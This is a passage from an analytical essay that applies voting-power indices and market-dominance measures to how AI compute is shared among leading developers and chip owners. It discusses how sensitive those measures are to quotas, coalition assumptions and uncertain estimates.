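In the third row, OpenAI gains power because DeepMind is smaller. OpenAI can now win with either DeepMind or Anthropic, while those two can't win together.

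The fourth row adds Colossus 1, which Anthropic leased in 2026, to Anthropic's December 2025 fleet. Any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would then have more than half of the compute, so Meta would have no power despite its 16%, like the Nassau member with 21 votes. But DeepMind and Anthropic would have only 50.2% between them. If Colossus 1 had 290,000 H100e instead of 300,000, they would fall just short of half, and the powers would be those in the third row. The intervals are hundreds of thousands of H100e wide, so the index is a poor basis for a precise claim about Meta.

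The HHI ranges only from 2,127 to 2,360 across all these cases. It hardly responds to changes that decide who can win, but small errors also affect it much less.

At a two-thirds quota, Anthropic still has four swings and a 25% chance of being decisive. Its normalised figure rises from 14% to 18% only because OpenAI, DeepMind and SpaceXAI have fewer swings. Felsenthal and Machover warn against reading such a rise as a gain in power, and admit to having made that mistake themselves. The total amount of power changes with the rule, so comparing normalised figures under two different quotas does not show who gained.

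In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action, which is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose without it, from its power to initiate action, which is the fraction of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. With a majority quota, OpenAI has 50% on both measures. With a two-thirds quota, only eight coalitions win, and OpenAI is essential to six of them, so its power to prevent action rises to 75%. It could turn only six of the 24 losing coalitions into winning ones, so its power to initiate action falls to 25%. A higher quota can therefore make it harder for a company to decide public matters but easier for it to block checks on its power.

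### The Nakamoto coefficient

A simpler measure is the smallest number of holders whose combined share exceeds half. Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), proposed it for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, with 51% as the usual threshold. They named it the Nakamoto coefficient after Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. Harding, in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, disliked the name.

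The coefficient is the smallest number of parties whose combined share passes 50%. OpenAI and DeepMind have 54.2% of the five developers' total, so the coefficient for developers is two. Among owners of the world's AI chips, Google and Microsoft have 42.5% and Amazon brings them to 55%, so the coefficient for owners is three. If Google had only 4.25 million H100e, the bottom of its range, the same three would still have 53%. The coefficient for owners is therefore fairly secure, more so than the one for developers.

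The choice of total matters as much as it does for the HHI. The five developers used 31% of the 20 million H100e that buyers had received, so even all five together would not reach half. Grouping chips by the owner's country gives a coefficient of one because American companies own most of them. Grouping them by designer also gives one because Nvidia designed about 65%.

Srinivasan and Lee also allow other thresholds. With a threshold of two thirds, three developers are enough. Among chip owners, the four largest have 66.25%, just under two thirds, so the coefficient rises from three to five.

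Srinivasan and Lee score a whole system by the lowest coefficient among its essential parts, because an attacker needs to control only one of those parts. Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored one because most users of each ran the same software. The AI supply chain would also score one, because ASML has a monopoly in advanced lithography. It would still score one if a hundred new cloud companies opened, so the separate coefficients are more informative than the minimum. Srinivasan and Lee accept that people will disagree about which parts are essential.

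### Many small owners

Calculating a power index requires every member's weight, but nobody can list all the owners of AI chips. John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley dealt with this kind of problem in *Values of Large Games II* (1978) by keeping a few major players and treating everyone else as an "ocean" of infinitely many tiny, unorganised players.

The simplest case has one major player with a share w, below one half, and an ocean with the rest. Members join in random order, so the major player arrives after some random fraction u of the ocean. It is pivotal if the ocean has not yet reached half by itself but does so with the major player's help:

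u × (1 − w) < ½ ≤ u × (1 − w) + w

This holds over a range of u of width w ÷ (1 − w), which is therefore the Shapley-Shubik index. If Google held 25% of AI chips and an ocean held the other 75%, Google's index would be 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%. With several major players, the index is the sum of the results for each group of them that might have arrived first.

The Banzhaf version is easier to calculate. If infinitely many tiny owners each vote by tossing a coin, half of their total weight goes to each side. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), Leech therefore uses a result by Pradeep Dubey and Shapley to remove this ocean of owners and lower the quota by half the ocean's weight. The five hyperscalers own 71.25% of AI chips, so the ocean has 28.75% and the quota falls from 50% to about 35.6%.

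| Owner | Share of AI chips | Shapley-Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 29.4% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 11.7% | 16.7% |
| Meta | 11.25% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Oracle | 5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Ocean | 28.75% | 26.4% | Left out |

In the Banzhaf calculation, Google wins in coalition with any one of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and those three can win without Google only if they all combine. Adding Oracle to a coalition never changes the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik figures are close to the companies' shares of compute.

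Leech found the same contrast in 444 large British companies, using shareholdings from 1985 and 1986. Case studies and financial practice suggest that a shareholder with 20 to 30% often controls a company if the other shares are widely scattered, but not if a second holder is about as large. The two largest shareholders had 22% and 3.5% of Sun Life, and almost 23% each of Liberty. The Banzhaf index gave the largest holder at least 98% of the power at Sun Life and between 20% and 24% at Liberty, depending on how the unobserved shares were divided. The Shapley-Shubik index gave 28% and 25%, barely distinguishing the company with a controlling shareholder from the one without. Leech concluded that the Banzhaf index measured shareholders' power better.

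His result doesn't settle the choice for AI compute. Shareholders have formal votes, and thousands of small shareholders are unlikely to coordinate. The residual in the chip data includes Chinese companies, whose government might direct them together, and CoreWeave, which is nearly as large as Oracle. Moving CoreWeave out of the ocean and treating it as a major player cuts Google's normalised Banzhaf figure from 50% to 36% and raises Oracle's from 0% to 7%, even though no chips change hands. The result therefore depends heavily on which companies the researcher treats as major players and which as part of the ocean.

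### Compute casts no votes

The Banzhaf index depends on a quota that determines which coalitions win. Nassau's supervisors voted under a written rule that set one, but AI developers don't vote with their chips, and no rule gives control to whoever has half of them. Without a quota, swings are undefined, so OpenAI's Banzhaf index of 2/7 doesn't show that it has 2/7 of the power over AI.

One reply is that a quota can come from something other than a vote. *Market Definition: A Sensitivity Analysis* (Koh 2024) uses an HHI threshold of 1,800 as the quota. In its example, an investigator is unsure whether three firms with sales of 9, 6 and 3 belong in a market. The HHI passes 1,800 only if the investigator leaves out the first firm and at least one of the other two. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the first firm two thirds of the power to change the conclusion and the other two a sixth each,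 although the second firm sells twice as much as the third.

For AI compute, the quota could be the amount a project needs. Training a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times as much as Grok 4, in 100 days would take about 1.46 million H100e if the chips sustained 40% of their rated speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI or DeepMind could have done it alone by using its whole fleet, and any two of the other three could have done it together. The normalised Banzhaf values are again 2/7 for each of the top two and 1/7 for each of the rest.

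Unlike in the majority case, separate coalitions can win at the same time when a project needs less than half the compute. OpenAI and DeepMind could both go ahead, and neither could stop the other. An index that counts swings therefore does not measure anyone's ability to block the project. A list of the coalitions that can reach the threshold is more useful to a government than the index, but the government would also need to know whether the companies could link their chips well enough to use them for one run.

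Another objection, which Gelman, Katz and Bafumi make in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, is that real votes do not behave like independent coin tosses. If all five developers always took the same side, none of them would ever be decisive. Penrose defended the assumption by arguing that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting looks more random from outside. That is reasonable for designing a permanent assembly, but less so for five companies whose interests are partly known.

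A researcher can instead limit the calculation to plausible coalitions. If OpenAI and DeepMind would never cooperate, the researcher deletes every coalition that contains both. Each of the five developers then has four swings, so all have equal power.

Guillermo Owen devised an index for cases where some members always act together. It counts only the orders in which allies join consecutively. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) uses it alongside the other two to explain the outputs of AI models. If Google's stake in Anthropic made DeepMind and Anthropic permanent allies, they would have 45.2% of the five developers' compute and could win with any one of the other three, so OpenAI would be no more useful to them than SpaceXAI. OpenAI's power would fall from 30% to 16.7%, the same as Meta's and SpaceXAI's. DeepMind's would rise to 33.3% and Anthropic's to 16.7%.

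This alliance is an assumption, since Google is a silent investor. Assuming it changes OpenAI's power far more than most errors in the chip estimates would change its share of compute. Evidence about which companies would act together is therefore at least as useful for this method as a better count of their chips.

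## Dominance measures applied to AI compute

Suppose one company owns 40% of a country's AI chips and sixty others own 1% each. The HHI is 1,600 + 60, or 1,660. In a second country, four companies own 25% each, and the HHI is 2,500. Only the second market is highly concentrated by the American thresholds, even though its four companies are the same size and the first market has a leader.

This ranking makes sense if the worry is collusion, because four companies can keep to a secret agreement more easily than 61 can. It makes less sense for the worry that dominance measures address, which is that one company can do as it likes because no rival is large enough to resist.

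### Three measures from industrial economics

The economist John Kwoka's dominance index uses the gaps between companies of neighbouring rank. With the percentage shares listed from largest to smallest,

Kwoka's index = (s₁ − s₂)² + (s₂ − s₃)² + … + (s_N−1 − s_N)²

The first country scores 39², or 1,521, and the second scores 0. Squaring the gaps makes one wide gap count for more than several narrow ones.

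Kwoka's own research is a reason to be careful with this index. Kwoka (1977), in *The Effect of Market Shares and Share Distribution on Industry Performance*, compared profit margins in 314 US manufacturing industries with the shares of their largest firms. Margins were higher where the leader was larger, but the second firm's share mattered about twice as much. A large third firm seemed to lower margins, although that result was not quite statistically significant. A second firm nearly as large as the leader may therefore be bad for customers, but the small gap between the two adds almost nothing to the dominance index. A market with two companies at 40% each and twenty at 1% each scores 1,521, the same as the first country with its lone leader.

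García Alba Iduñate, in *A Size Dominance Index for Market Structure Analysis*, applies the HHI twice. He was a member of Mexico's competition commission when he wrote the paper in 1994. The first step is to find the fraction of the HHI that each company contributes, and the second is to square those fractions and add them up:

hᵢ = sᵢ² ÷ HHI

P = h₁² + h₂² + … + h_N²

In the first country, the leader contributes 1,600 of the 1,660 HHI points, or 96%, and P is 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, each company contributes a quarter of the points, and P is 0.25. When all companies are equal, P equals the HHI on its 0-to-1 scale.

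García Alba wanted an index that could fall after a merger, because the HHI always rises after one. Suppose a leader has 60% of a market and two rivals have 20% each. If the rivals merge, the HHI rises from 4,400 to 5,200, but his index, P, falls from 0.69 to 0.57. He argued that one rival with 40% can compete with the leader better than two with 20% each. He proved that P always rises when the largest company buys another, and always falls when rivals merge in a market where the leader has more than half.

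He also proposed two warning levels. An authority should look closely at any merger that leaves P above 0.25, even if the merger lowers P. A company that contributes more than 25% of the HHI probably has significant market power.

Mexico's competition commission used the dominance index for years but dropped it in May 2015 and kept the HHI. According to a Mondaq article, the commission's reasons were that the index had no clear link to economic theory and could understate the danger of a merger that left fewer competitors. The article disagrees with the decision, because a falling index had helped show in earlier cases that a merger would create a stronger challenger to a dominant company. The telecommunications law still used the index at the time, so two Mexican authorities were judging mergers by different measures.

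Melnik, Shy and Stenbacka (2008), in *Assessing market dominance*, proposed a measure that depends only on the two largest companies. It gives the market share that a company needs in order to count as dominant, and rOpenSci's *concstats_sten*, a software function for calculating it, returns that share as a decimal. The usual formula, with shares as fractions, is

Share needed = ½ × [1 − γ × (s₁² − s₂²)]

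The analyst chooses the parameter γ for the industry. If the two largest companies have equal market shares, the threshold for dominance is half the market. The threshold falls as the largest company's lead over the second-largest grows.

With γ at 1, the leader in the first country would need a 42% share to count as dominant, so its 40% falls just short. With γ at 1.3, it would need 39.6% and would count as dominant. Even in a market this lopsided, the result therefore depends on γ, which the analyst has to choose.

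### Two measures from the study of states

Political scientists had a similar problem measuring power among states. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, wanted to compare the major powers from 1816 to 1965, when there were between five and eight of them. The HHI was awkward for this because its minimum depends on the number of holders. The minimum is 2,000 for five states and 1,250 for eight.

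Their index, known as CON, is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of states. With the HHI on its 0-to-1 scale, this simplifies to

CON = √[(HHI − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

CON is the square root of the normalised HHI. It is 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything. The country with the 40% leader scores 0.39 and the country with four equal companies scores 0.

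Ray and Singer also wanted the index to rise if small states joined the system while the leader kept its share. If one state has 90% of the power and two others have 5% each, CON is 0.85. If the other 10% is instead split equally among four states, CON is 0.88, while the HHI falls slightly. Ray and Singer reasoned that a smaller fraction of the states then holds the same 90%. They accepted that an economist studying an industry might want the index to fall, because new firms have entered the market.

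The shares used to calculate CON usually come from the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Correlates of War's *data sets* list its six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. A state's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals, none of which measures computing capacity. The current data run from 1816 to 2022. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to *cow_nmc* in the documentation for the peacesciencer software package.

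### Whether concentrated power brings peace

J. David Singer and two colleagues proposed in 1972 that the concentration of capabilities among the major powers would affect how much war they fought. Concentration could plausibly reduce war or increase it. A state far ahead of the others may deter them from fighting, or it may attack because it has little to fear. States of equal strength may deter one another, or each may think it can win.

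Decades of research have not settled how the concentration of power relates to conflict between states. *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010) reviewed almost forty years of work on the CON index. One book had called CON the single most potent predictor of such conflict, but Ray and Bentley found that the results were inconsistent and the theories behind them tended to be implausible or illogical. They did not attribute these problems to the index itself. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree about whether equal power or a large imbalance is more likely to start a military dispute.

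Absolute size may matter too, but CON would stay the same if every country doubled its army. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight.

These findings concern wars between states, and AI developers may behave differently. But the findings are a good reason not to treat a low dominance score as reassuring. Developers with nearly equal amounts of compute might keep one another in check, or they might race and cut corners on safety.

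### The scores for the five developers

The table shows the measures for the two invented countries and for Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading American developers in December 2025. The last column assumes a merger between Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI.

| Measure | 40% leader, sixty with 1% | Four equal companies | Five developers | After the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,660 | 2,500 | 2,219 | 2,545 |
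| Kwoka's index | 1,521 | 0 | 97 | 46 |
| García Alba's P | 0.929 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| Leader's share | 40% | 25% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Share needed for dominance (γ = 1) | 42.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| CON | 0.39 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The HHI for the five developers is well above the US threshold of 1,800. By most of the other measures, the developers are fairly similar in size and none is dominant. OpenAI's share is 28.4%, and it would need 49.3% to count as dominant. It could pass that test only if γ were about 30.

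The difference arises mainly because 2,000 of the HHI's 2,219 points reflect the fact that the list has only five developers. Kwoka's index and CON exclude that part because both are zero when all holders have equal shares, however few holders there are.

García Alba's P is the exception. Its value of 0.269 is above his warning level of 0.25, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind contribute 36% and 30% of the HHI, so he would suspect both of having significant market power. P is this high partly because it rises when there are fewer developers, even if none of them leads. It would be 0.20 for five equal developers and 0.33 for three.

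The Kwoka score of 97 also comes mostly from gaps between companies below the leader. Only 7 points come from OpenAI's lead over DeepMind. Another 41 come from the gap between DeepMind and Anthropic, and 39 come from the gap between Meta and SpaceXAI, which has no bearing on who leads.

Merging Meta's laboratory with SpaceXAI would raise the HHI by 326 points, enough to trigger the American presumption of harm if the five developers were a legal market. But the other three indices would all fall, because the merged company would have a 26.3% share, close behind OpenAI's. The Mexican commission worried about this kind of case. Customers would have four developers to choose from instead of five, and closer competition between the two largest might not make up for the loss. An authority would still examine the merger under García Alba's own rule, because P would be above 0.25.

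### How secure the scores are

The finding that no developer is dominant holds even with large errors in the estimates. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would lead with 36% of the five developers' compute, below the 46.6% it would then need to count as dominant. Kwoka's index would more than double to 226, and P would rise to 0.36. The data are too uncertain to identify the leader with confidence, but they suggest that any leader has well under half of the compute.

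CON is much less reliable because, like the normalised HHI, it depends on how many small developers the researcher lists. Adding five developers with almost no compute would leave the HHI at 2,219 but raise CON from 0.17 to 0.37, nearly the score of the country with the 40% leader. Historians broadly agree on which states were major powers in 1900, but nobody has a comparable list of AI developers, so a CON score for them means little unless the researcher states how many were counted and justifies the cutoff.

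P has the opposite problem. If countless tiny users hold the rest of the world's compute, the HHI falls from 2,219 to 208, but P stays at 0.269, because tiny users hardly change anyone's fraction of the HHI. A company with 1% of a market would score close to 1, the same as a monopolist, if all its rivals were small enough. A high P is therefore evidence of dominance only if the leader's share is also large.

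### A lead in time

A developer's lead is often easier to understand in months than in percentage points. If a fleet grows by a factor g each year, its lead over a smaller fleet is

Lead in years = ln(larger fleet ÷ smaller fleet) ÷ ln(g)

One company's lead over another can be measured in time, as how long ago the larger fleet was the size that the smaller one is now. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1,743,000 a year later, a factor of 4.5. At that growth rate, OpenAI was about three weeks ahead of DeepMind at the end of 2025, three months ahead of Anthropic and eight months ahead of SpaceXAI.

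If OpenAI's fleet had grown by only 50% a year to reach the same size, those leads would be about three months, 11 months and two and a half years. The shares and every score in the table would be the same. Therefore, no measure based only on shares at one date can show how long a rival would need to catch up.

Even these leads are only in hardware. A developer that finds a better training method may be months ahead of a rival with the same number of chips, and neither compute shares nor fleet growth would measure that lead.

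### The largest single run

Fleet shares are also a poor guide to who can make, or has made, the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. The size of a developer's largest run depends on how much of its fleet it commits to one job. If OpenAI used 5% of its chips for a run and DeepMind used half of its chips for the same length of time, DeepMind's run would be about nine times as large, even though OpenAI has the larger fleet.

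SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, with 10% of their combined compute, but it carried out the largest known training run, for Grok 4, when it was still called xAI. A composite score for developers, built from several shares as CINC is, would rank SpaceXAI near the top or the bottom depending on the weights on fleet size and training runs.

The dominance test also gives a different result for runs. In the list of models from mid-2025, xAI had 51% of the total compute, counting only each developer's largest run. The share needed for dominance is never more than 50%, so xAI was dominant whatever the value of γ. But if Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has no compute estimate, had used as much compute as xAI's Grok-3, each company would have had about 35%, and neither would have been dominant.
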